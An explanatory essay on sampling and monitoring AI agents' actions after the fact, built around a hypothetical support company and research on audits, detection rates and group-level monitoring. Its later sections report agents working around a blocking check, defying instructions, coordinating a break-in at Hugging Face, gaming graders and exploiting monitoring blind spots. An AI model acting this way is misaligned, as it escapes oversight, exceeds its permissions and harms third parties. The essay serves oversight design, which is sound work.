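A company can run the same check before an action, to block mistakes, or afterwards, to flag them for repair. Blocking prevents the harm, but every action has to wait for the check, and each false positive holds up a customer. Flagging lets the work continue and gives the checker more evidence, because it can compare the database before and after the change. But any mistake remains until someone repairs it.

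Anthropic's auto mode runs a check before an agent hands part of its task to a helper agent, and another when the helper returns its work. The first check can block the handover. The second only adds a warning for the main agent, since it is too late to prevent what the helper has done.

For a reversible action, the choice depends on what the delay before repair costs. In the example with 100,000 actions, blocking stops 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. If a later check would catch the same 83, blocking is worthwhile only if

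83 × extra harm from waiting > 400 × cost of a wrong block.

If a wrong block costs the support company £1 of staff time, the extra harm has to exceed about £4.80 for each dangerous action. (Reviewing false flags later also takes staff time, which would lower that threshold.)

If parcels leave at 6 p.m., an address change at 10 a.m. does almost no harm in the next few minutes, so the company can let it through and check it afterwards. At 5:59 p.m., the company should block the change or hold it until the check has finished. A simple rule that takes milliseconds and rarely raises a false alarm, such as comparing account numbers, can run before the action at any time of day. Checking whether a customer agreed to a new tariff takes longer. This check can come after the agent requests the switch only if the company delays the switch until the next day, because a later refund can't make up for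 missing consent.

The company also shouldn't undo flagged actions automatically unless most flags are right. At the rates in the example, it would reverse almost five correct changes for each dangerous one. It can instead pause any further effects, such as the dispatch of a parcel, while a person looks at the case. At 20,000 changes a day, a false-positive rate of 0.4% produces about 80 false flags, which a reviewer can clear in an hour and twenty minutes at a minute each. The fast filter alone would produce about 1,700 false flags, or 28 hours of work every day.

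## Drawing a sample for people to review

Reviewing flagged actions shows how often an automatic check raises false alarms, but not how many mistakes it misses. To estimate the misses, people also have to review a random sample of the actions that no check flagged. People who pick cases by hand tend to pick odd-looking ones, which aren't representative of the rest.

Social media companies faced this problem before AI agents existed. Facebook (2021) reported that its own systems had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. Facebook acknowledged that this figure leaves out hate speech that nobody found. If software finds 97 hateful posts and users report three, the figure is 97% whether ten or ten thousand others remain online.

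Meta, Facebook's parent company, estimates *prevalence*, the share of content views that show material breaking its rules. Staff label a sample of views, so the estimate includes violations that neither software nor users caught.

Reviewing unflagged cases can also reveal kinds of mistake that a check can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in a US food-aid programme. When the AI check caught 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by adding ordinary reviews. When the check caught every error it was able to detect, those numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it still missed some types of error. The simulation shows how ordinary reviews can help, but its detection rates were assumed, so the benefit in practice could differ.

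The support company could benefit in the same way. If its database links Maria Jensen's email address to the wrong account, a reviewer might still notice that her message mentions an old address that isn't on the account.

### Simple random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a *simple random sample*, every action has the same chance of selection. For example, software could give each of the support company's 20,000 daily changes a random number and send the 200 with the lowest numbers to reviewers. The *sampling rate*, or the share of actions selected for review, would be 1%. The share of wrong actions in the sample is an *unbiased* estimate of the share among all actions, meaning it is right on average over many samples. Reviewing the first 200 changes of the morning would take as much work but would miss a fault that began at noon.

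When mistakes are rare, reviewers of a simple random sample spend nearly all their time on correct actions. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019) explains that uniform samples of YouTube videos typically contained too few violations for an accurate estimate. A company may also want to check some actions more closely because mistakes in them do more harm.

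In a *stratified sample*, the company divides actions into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Meta does this for some violations. If people saw more of them in Groups than in Feed, for instance, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. The support company could review tariff changes more often than ticket closures:

| Change | Made | Reviewed | Chance of selection | Found wrong | Each counts as | Estimated wrong |
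|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | 4,000 | 80 | 2% | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Address | 4,000 | 50 | 1.25% | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Credit | 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Delivery date | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Ticket closure | 4,000 | 10 | 0.25% | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| All | 20,000 | 200 | | 3 | | 180 |

To estimate how many changes are wrong each day, the company counts each wrong action in the sample as 1/π actions, where π is the action's chance of selection. The three wrong changes in the sample of 200 then give an estimate of 180 a day, or 0.9%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 300 a day, or 1.5%, which is misleading because the sample contains a disproportionate number of tariff and address changes, where the mistakes were.

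This weighting makes the estimate unbiased. A wrong tariff change has a 2% chance of being selected. It adds nothing in 98 of 100 samples and counts as 50 in the other two, so on average it counts as 2% × 50 = 1. Any single estimate can still be far off. If one of the ten ticket closures had been wrong, it would have added 400 and more than tripled the total.

In a *risk-weighted sample*, each action has its own chance of selection, based on a score of how likely it is to be wrong. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

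views × (risk score + a small constant).

The sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations when Pinterest selected items by risk score and views rather than by views alone. The score affects only which items Pinterest reviews, not whether it counts them as violations. The constant gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection. Without it, items with a score of zero would never be selected, and no weighting could make the estimate account for violations among them.

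Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, including the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But when they raised the score to the fourth power, the weights varied so much that the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Pinterest tracks this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted reviews that would give about the same precision. With the fourth power, the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the reviews done. Making the score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but didn't bias the estimate.

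A company can also combine flagged and unflagged actions into a single weighted sample. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) propose that an expert review every AI decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-check the rest at a small fixed rate. An error found below the threshold counts once, because the expert reviews every decision there. If the spot-check rate is 2%, an error found above the threshold counts as 50.

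The method moves the threshold after each error to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a target. With a target of 10%, one error found in a spot check raises the threshold by the same amount that 440 errors found below the threshold lower it in total. These changes cancel out when the share is at the target. The spot-checked error represents 50 errors, 49 of which escaped review, so 49 of the 490 errors (440 + 50) escaped, or 10%.

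This works even if the confidence scores are poor, though the expert then has to review more decisions. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and image labelling, the share of errors that escaped review mostly stayed close to the target. But the mathematical guarantee is weak when errors are rare. At a spot-check rate of 2%, it allows that share to differ from the target by more than five percentage points even after 1,000 errors.

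### How many reviews it takes to find a mistake

Suppose a share *p* of actions is wrong and a reviewer recognises every wrong action. A random review finds nothing with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent reviews all find nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong action is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong action, (1 − p)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, so the company needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) reviews, rounded up. The table gives the number of reviews for this and other chances.

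| Share of actions wrong | 50% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question staff at AI companies about selected pieces of research, to find out whether anyone there still understands work that AI has largely done. It gives the number of audits needed for a 50%, 90% or 99% chance of including at least one failure if 5%, 10% or 25% of the pieces would fail. At a 25% failure rate, 17 audits a quarter give a 99% chance. At lower failure rates, the paper advises auditors to rely more on warning signs.

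The support company needs many more reviews because its mistakes are probably much rarer, but each review takes far less time. A comprehension audit requires long preparation and a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. At a minute per review, 299 reviews take about five hours.

Other parts of the proposal by Bodkin and colleagues also suit the support company. Auditors may choose many cases for their importance or because of warning signs, but some audits should be random or stratified so that the results show trends. Auditors may normally drop a case after a first look, but they must go ahead with those selected at random. If an audit meeting doesn't take place in time, the result is "unable to assess" instead of a pass. The support company's reviewers likewise shouldn't skip a tedious case or mark an action as correct because its trace is missing, since either would make the agents' work look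 better than it is.

A sampling rate given as a percentage means little without the number of actions. The support company reviews 1% of its changes, which is 200 a day. If 0.1% of its changes are wrong, reviewers find at least one on 18% of days. If 1% are wrong, they find at least one on 87% of days. At the same sampling rate, a company with 500 actions a day would review five of them, and if 1% of its actions were wrong, reviewers would find one on 5% of days. A company with two million actions a day would review 20,000, and reviewers would almost certainly find an error every day even if only 0.1% of actions were wrong.

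A company needs 299 reviews to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of actions, whether its agents take 20,000 actions a day or two million. For a fault that affects 0.1% of actions, it needs 2,995 reviews, which take the support company 15 days at 200 reviews a day. Its agents make about 300 wrong changes in that time, so the right number of daily reviews depends on how many mistakes the company can tolerate.

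### When reviewers find nothing

If reviewers find no mistakes in 200 random changes, some of the other 19,800 may still be wrong. To get an upper limit, the company can ask how large the share of wrong changes could be before a clean sample became unlikely. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p for which a clean sample has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

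The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. After 200 clean reviews, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, so up to 300 of the day's 20,000 changes could be wrong. After a week of clean samples, or 1,400 reviews, it falls to about 0.2%, or 43 changes a day. The company can combine the days only if the agents worked the same way all week. If it updates the model on Thursday, the earlier reviews provide little evidence about the current error rate.

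The limit is higher if the company wants more confidence. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, tested whether fresh AI agents could match another agent's research result without seeing its experiments. All 96 attempts failed, so at 99% confidence, an attempt has at most a 4.68% chance of success. At 95% confidence, the limit would be 3.1%. The limit is also higher when there are fewer runs. Khurdi calculated that a task in AgentRelBench with no damage in eight runs could still have a damage rate of up to 36.9%, or up to 20.6% with no damage in 16 runs.

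For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit on their share of views. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. To support that limit, by the rule of three, reviewers would have to check 7,500 random views and find no terrorist propaganda.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every wrong action they see, and Gibbs and colleagues make the same assumption about their expert. But reviewers miss some. The *detection rate*, *s*, is the share of wrong actions in the sample that reviewers recognise. To account for it, the company replaces p with ps in the formulas. If reviewers recognise 80% of the wrong actions they see, the company needs 373 reviews instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding a 1% fault. After 200 clean reviews, the upper limit is about 1.9% instead of 1.5%.

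The company can also calculate how many wrong actions will occur, on average, up to and including the first one that reviewers find. If *f* is the sampling rate, reviewers find any given wrong action with probability fs, because the software has to select it and a reviewer has to recognise it. Call the average number M. The next wrong action adds one to the count. With probability 1 − fs nobody finds it, and the company is back where it started. Therefore

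M = 1 + (1 − fs)M, which gives M = 1/(fs).

At a sampling rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%, the agent takes an average of 1/(0.02 × 0.8) = 62.5 wrong actions up to and including the first one reviewers find. The actual number varies widely: half the time reviewers find at least one of the first 43, but about one time in 20 they miss all of the first 185. Doubling either rate halves the average, so improving detection can help as much as reviewing more actions.

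How common wrong actions are doesn't affect the average number that occur until one is selected for review, but it does affect how long that takes. If the agents make 40 wrong changes a day, 62.5 take about a day and a half, while at one a day they take two months. The agents will also make more mistakes while the selected action waits for review.

Reviewers also mark some correct actions as wrong, which matters most when real mistakes are rare. If *a* is the share of correct actions that they mark as wrong, then

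apparent share wrong = sp + a(1 − p).

In an example that Dobi and colleagues give, 0.1% of items break the rules and reviewers also wrongly mark 0.1% of acceptable items. About half of the apparent violations are then false. A company that knows both of its reviewers' error rates can correct the estimate:

p = (apparent share wrong − a) / (s − a).

The company can also ask a second reviewer to check the results. Meta sometimes has two people label the same sample, with a third to settle disagreements. A second reviewer who looks only at actions the first marked as wrong will remove false alarms but won't find mistakes the first reviewer missed.

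### Measuring the detection rate with planted cases

To measure the detection rate, a company can add cases with known mistakes to the review queue. It could change the account number in a copy of a finished run and show the copy only to reviewers, so that no customer's record changes. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 such cases, the estimated detection rate is 80%.

With only fifty cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 67% to 89%. At a sampling rate of 2%, the average number of wrong actions up to and including the first one found could be anywhere from 56 to 75.

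Airports use this method to monitor the people who screen baggage. Software inserts pictures of prohibited items into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. Real threats are so rare that screeners might otherwise get no feedback for a long time, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. But some of the inserted pictures look unrealistic and some are much harder to spot than others, so it isn't clear how well the results reflect screeners' ability to detect real threats.

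The support company will also overestimate the detection rate if it plants only obvious mistakes, such as a £2,000 credit. Real mistakes that reviewers missed and the company later discovered through complaints make better test cases. The company can also use ordinary cases that experts have already judged. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "golden set" of this kind, which specialists label and Pinterest uses as a benchmark for other labelling decisions.

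Planted cases can also test AI reviewers. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-written drafts with a limit on how many facts it could look up. In 25 faulty drafts for each limit, it caught 32% of the planted errors with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A detection rate therefore applies only to reviewers who have the same time and information as those in the test.

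The expected error rate also affected how much the model checked. When the instructions gave a rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. This was partly reasonable, because the instructions also put a cost on each look-up, and checking every line was worth it only at error rates above 4.5%. The experiment isn't evidence about people, but a company that plants many mistakes may make its reviewers more alert than usual, and so measure a higher detection rate than they would normally achieve.

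### How attentive reviewers are

People can be confident in their reviews and still miss most mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a *silent defect*, a fault that the available tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result as four or five out of five. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor way to estimate their detection rate.

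Time was a better guide than confidence to whether participants had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the code afterward. The detection rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An average can therefore hide a kind of mistake that reviewers almost never notice, so the support company should measure the rate separately for wrong accounts, wrong values and missing consent.

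Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that alertness fades quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. But the second figure comes from only six people, and over the whole session participants did about equally well before and after an obvious failure (39% and 40%). Their detection rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Either feedback or practice could explain the rise.

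The participants were completing tasks with the agent, not reviewing someone else's finished runs, so the support company's reviewers might do better or worse. If they also caught 39% of mistakes, then at a 2% sampling rate there would be an average of 128 wrong actions, instead of 62.5, up to and including the first one they caught.

There is little direct evidence about fatigue among people who review agents' actions afterwards. They may well tire in the same way as people who respond to approval prompts, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such a decline can go unnoticed for a long time before a failure reveals it.

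A reviewer who reads more actions can catch fewer mistakes, as in the model of fatigue in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes when reading 200 actions a day but only 25% when reading 600. That is equivalent to perfectly reviewing 160 actions in the first case and only 150 in the second, even though the second takes three times the work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests detecting fatigue by tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time, and preventing it by moving people between tasks. Disagreement may also fall because the agent has improved, and planted cases can help show which has happened. If reviewers still catch 80% of them, the agent has probably improved, but if they catch only 40%, their attention has slipped. Comparing catch rates from the first and last hour of a shift would show whether the company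 should limit how many actions one person reviews in a day.

### Estimating what the checks missed

Suppose the support company's automatic checks leave 100,000 changes unflagged over about five days. Reviewers read a random 600 of them and find two wrong. Two in 600 is 0.33%, so the best estimate is about 333 wrong changes among the 100,000. But the sample could easily have contained none or five. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.04% to 1.2%, or roughly 40 to 1,200 wrong changes. If reviewers catch only 80% of the mistakes in the changes they read, the range becomes roughly 50 to 1,500.

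The company can use this estimate to calculate the checks' miss rate. If reviewers also confirmed 500 wrong changes among the flagged ones, the checks missed about 333 of 833 mistakes, or 40%. But given the range of 40 to 1,200 missed mistakes, the miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 71%. A sample ten times as large, with 20 wrong changes in 6,000, would narrow the range to about 200 to 510 missed mistakes.

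When a check misses very few dangerous actions, even a large sample may not include one. In the earlier example with auto mode's error rates, the check let through 17 dangerous actions and about 99,500 harmless ones. A random sample of 600 allowed actions has only about a 10% chance of including one of the 17. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 16,000. If they found no dangerous actions in a sample of 600, the company could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 500 got through. A risk-weighted sample can have a better chance of including one if the company has a score that ranks some of the dangerous actions above most harmless ones, such as a score based on how close the check came to blocking each action.

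### Several actions from one run

The detection formula assumes that one wrong action doesn't make another in the sample more likely. This is a reasonable approximation if the support company picks 200 individual changes from across the day, because few of them will come from the same run. The assumption fails if reviewers read all five actions in each selected run.

Mistakes within a run tend to occur together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways this happens: an agent keeps wrong information and reuses it, or one error affects several later steps. In Maria Jensen's run, choosing account 9025 made four of the five changes wrong.

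The *correlation within runs*, ρ, measures how strongly mistakes cluster. When ρ is 0, one mistake doesn't make others in the run more likely, and when it is 1, the actions in a run are either all right or all wrong. Suppose 1% of actions are wrong and ρ is 0.3. If one action in a run is wrong, each of the others has a 31% chance of being wrong too (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99).

When each run has *m* actions, the correlation multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is therefore

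number of actions reviewed / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If reviewers read 300 actions from 60 runs and the correlation is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the sample is as informative as about 136 independent actions. If they find nothing wrong, the upper limit is about 2.2% (3/136), not 1% (3/300).

If the correlation were one, reading all 60 runs would give only as much information as reviewing 60 independent actions. If 1% of actions were wrong, 300 independent reviews would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong action, but reading the 60 runs would have only a 45% chance. The true correlation varies with the type of mistake, and the company can estimate it from runs it has already reviewed in full. Until it has enough of those runs, the cautious choice is to count each run as one review.

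Reading whole runs can still be more efficient, because the reviewer has to understand the customer's request only once. Suppose it takes a minute to read the request and a quarter of a minute to check each action. Five actions from different runs then take 6.25 minutes to review, while five from the same run take 2.25. At a correlation of 0.3, five actions from one run give as much information as about 2.3 independent ones, so review takes about one minute per independent action instead of 1.25. Above a correlation of about 0.44, reading single actions is more efficient, but a reviewer who sees only one action can't notice that the agent applied the same credit twice.

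## Failures spread over many actions or agents

Several actions can do harm together even if a reviewer would accept each of them, and one fault can cause the same mistake in thousands of runs before anyone reads the first. Both cases are problems for the third premise of the argument for doing without approval, which assumes that one particular action is wrong and that checks and samples find it while someone can still undo it.

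### The unit of review

The *unit of review* is what a company selects and judges as a whole. It can be one action, one run, or a group of runs that share something, such as a customer, prompt or model version. Reviewers can recognise a mistake only if the unit contains the evidence for it.

Suppose the support company gives a £20 welcome credit to anyone who moves to its Basic tariff. A customer on the Standard tariff asks for money off. The agent moves her to Basic, applies the credit and moves her back to Standard. She agreed to each change, and the agent had permission for each, but the company has paid £20 to someone who is still on her old tariff. A reviewer has to see all three actions to notice the problem. A reviewer who missed the move to Basic could think she had been on that tariff for a year. One who missed the credit would see no loss, and one who missed the move back would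 think she was entitled to the money.

If the company selects 5% of actions independently, the chance that the sample contains all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

If reviewers read all five actions in 5% of runs, they have a 5% chance of reading any given instance of the complete pattern, which is 400 times the chance when they sample single actions. They read 1,000 actions a day with either method. If the pattern occurs in 40 runs a day, the sample of single actions will contain a complete instance about once in 200 days, and the sample of whole runs will contain about two a day.

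A sample of single actions will include at least one of the three in 14% of cases (1 − 0.95³), but the reviewer will see an acceptable action and pass it. If reviewers opened the whole run behind every action they drew, they would see the complete pattern in 23% of cases (1 − 0.95⁵), but they would have to read about 900 runs a day instead of 200.

Sampling runs doesn't help if the pattern extends over several of them. If the customer writes on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, and the agent takes one of the three actions each time, a 5% sample that selects each run independently has only a 0.0125% chance of including all three runs. The company would instead have to select 5% of its customers and read everything the agents did on their accounts that month. Waiting for the later runs delays the review, so this method suits repeated credits better than a parcel that ships the next day.

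### Monitoring a whole run

A person can easily read a run of five actions, but some agents work for days. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, the same one that opened a public pull request contrary to its instructions. During limited internal use, staff observed unwanted behaviour that earlier evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

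In one case, a check blocked a step, and the model then worked around the check. Its comments to the user and its reasoning both stated this openly. Anyone who read the whole run could have seen what the model was trying to do, but the check evaluated each step separately.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also gave users a clearer view of the agent's work and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can halt the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

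To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed what it calls a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so they weren't an exact before-and-after comparison. Because the tasks came from failures OpenAI already knew about, the result provides little evidence of how well the safeguards would catch unfamiliar ones.

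The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. A company evaluating its monitor should rate a missed action by the harm it could have done, since a similar command may not time out. OpenAI has since restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company relies partly on the same monitor to detect such cases.

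Reading whole runs can become expensive as the runs get longer. A monitor that rereads the run after every action reads 15 actions in total for a five-action run, but about 500,000 for a 1,000-action run. If it checks only once every 50 actions, the total for the 1,000-action run falls to 10,500, but the agent can take dozens of actions before the next check. A company whose agents do long runs therefore still needs checks on single actions, which can stop an obviously bad step immediately.

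### Failures with a common cause

Nuclear safety engineers have long worried about *common cause failures*, which the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. For example, a spare pump gives little protection if the same maintenance error has disabled both pumps. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components that have a high potential for such failures, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. By this standard, all the support company's agents belong in one group, since every run may use the same model, prompt and tools.

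An average error rate doesn't show whether failures have a common cause. Suppose an average of 1% of the support company's 4,000 daily runs go wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 40 runs fail each day, and staff who need three minutes to repair each one spend two hours a day on repairs. But the average would also be 1% if every run went well for 99 days and a faulty prompt then spoiled every run on the hundredth. Staff would then need 200 hours to repair that day's runs.

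A fault that affects only some runs is harder to trace than one that spoils every run, which the first review will reveal. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server. More than three weeks later, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, and the share grew to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many misrouted, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server.

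Complaints jumped on the day of the routine change, but Anthropic didn't immediately link them to it. Two other faults were causing different symptoms at the same time, and the combined reports looked like random variation. Anthropic normally tries changes on a small group of users first, but its evaluations didn't capture the problem users were reporting.

A prompt can cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes, one of which was an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the instruction. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. These faults made answers worse and aren't known to have caused a series of harmful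 actions, but a badly worded line in the support agents' prompt would reach every customer just as quickly.

### Measures across many runs

Reviewers who read one run at a time may miss a cause shared by failures in several runs, even if they read carefully. To find it, the company needs *group-level measures*, which it calculates from many runs together.

One such measure counts how many runs affect the same target. Suppose that in one day the agents enter the same new address on ten different accounts. Each change looks normal on its own, and a random 5% sample of runs has a 9% chance of including two or more of the ten. A search for addresses that appear on many accounts would find all ten within seconds. The address might belong to a student residence, so a person should review the changes before anyone reverses them.

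Total volume is another useful measure, particularly for large faults. If the agents normally apply about 3,900 to 4,100 credits a day, an extra 400 will stand out but an extra 40 won't. The company can detect smaller faults by counting rare events. In the welcome-credit example, it could count accounts that change tariff twice in one day. If there are normally two of these, 40 more will be obvious.

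It also helps to calculate each measure separately for different groups of runs. If a fault spoils 32 of 4,000 runs, the overall rate is 0.8%. But if all 32 were among the 80 runs on one server, the rate on that server is 40%. The company can make the same comparison between prompts, model versions or types of request if each run's record includes them.

Comparing runs before and after an update can reveal a change in behaviour even when nobody knows what to look for. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Any one of those edits could look normal. In its own account, Anthropic didn't confirm everything in her audit, but it acknowledged symptoms close to those she described.

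*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that helps with such comparisons. A language model summarises each action without the details of the task. The tool then places similar summaries together on a map and highlights areas where one group of runs has more actions than the others. A person reads a few examples from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

In one coding test, the tool highlighted actions in which a model looked through a project's history, which turned out to contain the answers. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another test, it described the action as routine until they told it about the problem.

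In three experiments, people checking actions in the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed problem after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. However, the misbehaviour in all three was much more common in one group than in the others. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that the agents made equally often before and after an update, so the company still needs random samples.

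A gradual release limits the damage while the company makes the comparison. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of faulty runs from 1% to 3%. Reviewers need to read about 760 runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. If 200 of the 4,000 daily runs use the new prompt and reviewers read all 200, this takes nearly four days, during which about 23 of those runs go wrong. If all 4,000 use it and reviewers still read 200 a day, about 460 go wrong in the same time. A scope rule or state comparison that covers every run could detect some faults much sooner.

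### What one run doesn't show about a group

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

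The break-in at another company shows why someone has to monitor the agents as a group as well as individually, although a break-in is not the kind of reversible action that suits review after the fact. A reviewer who read one of these runs could learn that an agent was in contact with others, but not that hundreds were working on the same thing. METR took a random sample of 30 runs and found that nine of the agents had received assignments that traced back to a single agent. Reviewers can therefore find connections between agents in a sample of runs, but only if they look for links between the runs as well as mistakes within each one.

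The total volume of activity was a warning sign before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were so active on 4 July that they knocked out a shared internal service. Staff opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. In late May, a different team had seen signs of contact between agents that could have helped to explain the outage, but the leaders of the July response didn't grasp how significant those signs were.

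*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap at an imagined company with 45 customer-service agents. Three teams each monitor 15 of the agents with their own system. Every agent looks normal to the team monitoring it, and no team notices a pattern that spans the whole company. The support company could easily create the same problem by having separate teams monitor credits, deliveries and tariffs.

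Grouping the agents by task also pointed to a common cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale at the support company. If a database fault locked the address field on some accounts, agents might start putting new addresses in the notes or opening duplicate accounts. Each run would look helpful on its own, but counting these workarounds by account type would lead the company to the locked field.

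It's less clear that only a group-level measure could have caught the attack. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company wasn't running such monitors on these tests, and it made this estimate after it knew what had happened. The METR investigation didn't confirm the estimate. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigation's scope, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators.

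Other research supports watching groups more directly. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) pooled weak signals from many transcripts of simulated traffic. This caught misuse spread across transcripts about 30% earlier than judging each transcript alone, though the advantage narrowed as the amount of harmless traffic grew.

A company that discovers a group failure must also be able to stop the group. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a planned trigger for escalation. OpenAI is also building tools to halt its tests by workload, type of agent or task. The support company could pause every run that uses a faulty prompt and let the others continue.

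### Why selection should be unpredictable

Nobody should be able to predict which runs the company will review, partly because a regular schedule can coincide with a regular fault. Suppose the company distributes its runs in rotation over 20 servers, one of which has an outdated prompt, and reviewers read every twentieth run. They will read runs from only one server, so they will see the fault either every time or never. If they instead choose 200 runs at random, about ten will come from the faulty server, and the chance that none do is below 0.01%.

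Agents may also adapt to the checks they expect. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that such models can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often reasoned about how the test would grade them. Some continued the attack for days to satisfy a condition that OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check. An agent's beliefs about monitoring can therefore affect its actions even when those beliefs are wrong.

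A support agent that takes five actions and remembers nothing between runs has little opportunity to learn a review schedule, but the people who maintain it can learn one. If reviewers only read credits above £10, engineers will keep correcting the prompt for those cases, and the reported error rate will fall while errors in smaller credits remain as common as before.

The company can avoid these problems by having separate software draw a random number for each run after the run ends, so the agent can't behave differently in the runs that people will read. The software should keep the selection where agents can't see it. The company can still give risky runs a higher chance of selection, and it can announce the sampling rate without revealing which runs it has picked.

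### When to judge a reversible action as part of its run

A reviewer can judge a reversible action on its own if the action, the customer's request and the affected record contain everything that determines whether it was right. For example, to check a corrected address, the reviewer needs only the address in the customer's message and proof that the account is hers. Reviewers should read the whole run in these cases:

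- **The action depends on an earlier step.** A tariff change needs prior consent, and a credit may be wrong because the agent has already applied it.
- **Several actions have a combined result that the company wouldn't accept.** The welcome credit is an example.
- **The agent acts after a refusal.** An ordinary-looking change may be a way around a limit that stopped the agent a moment earlier.
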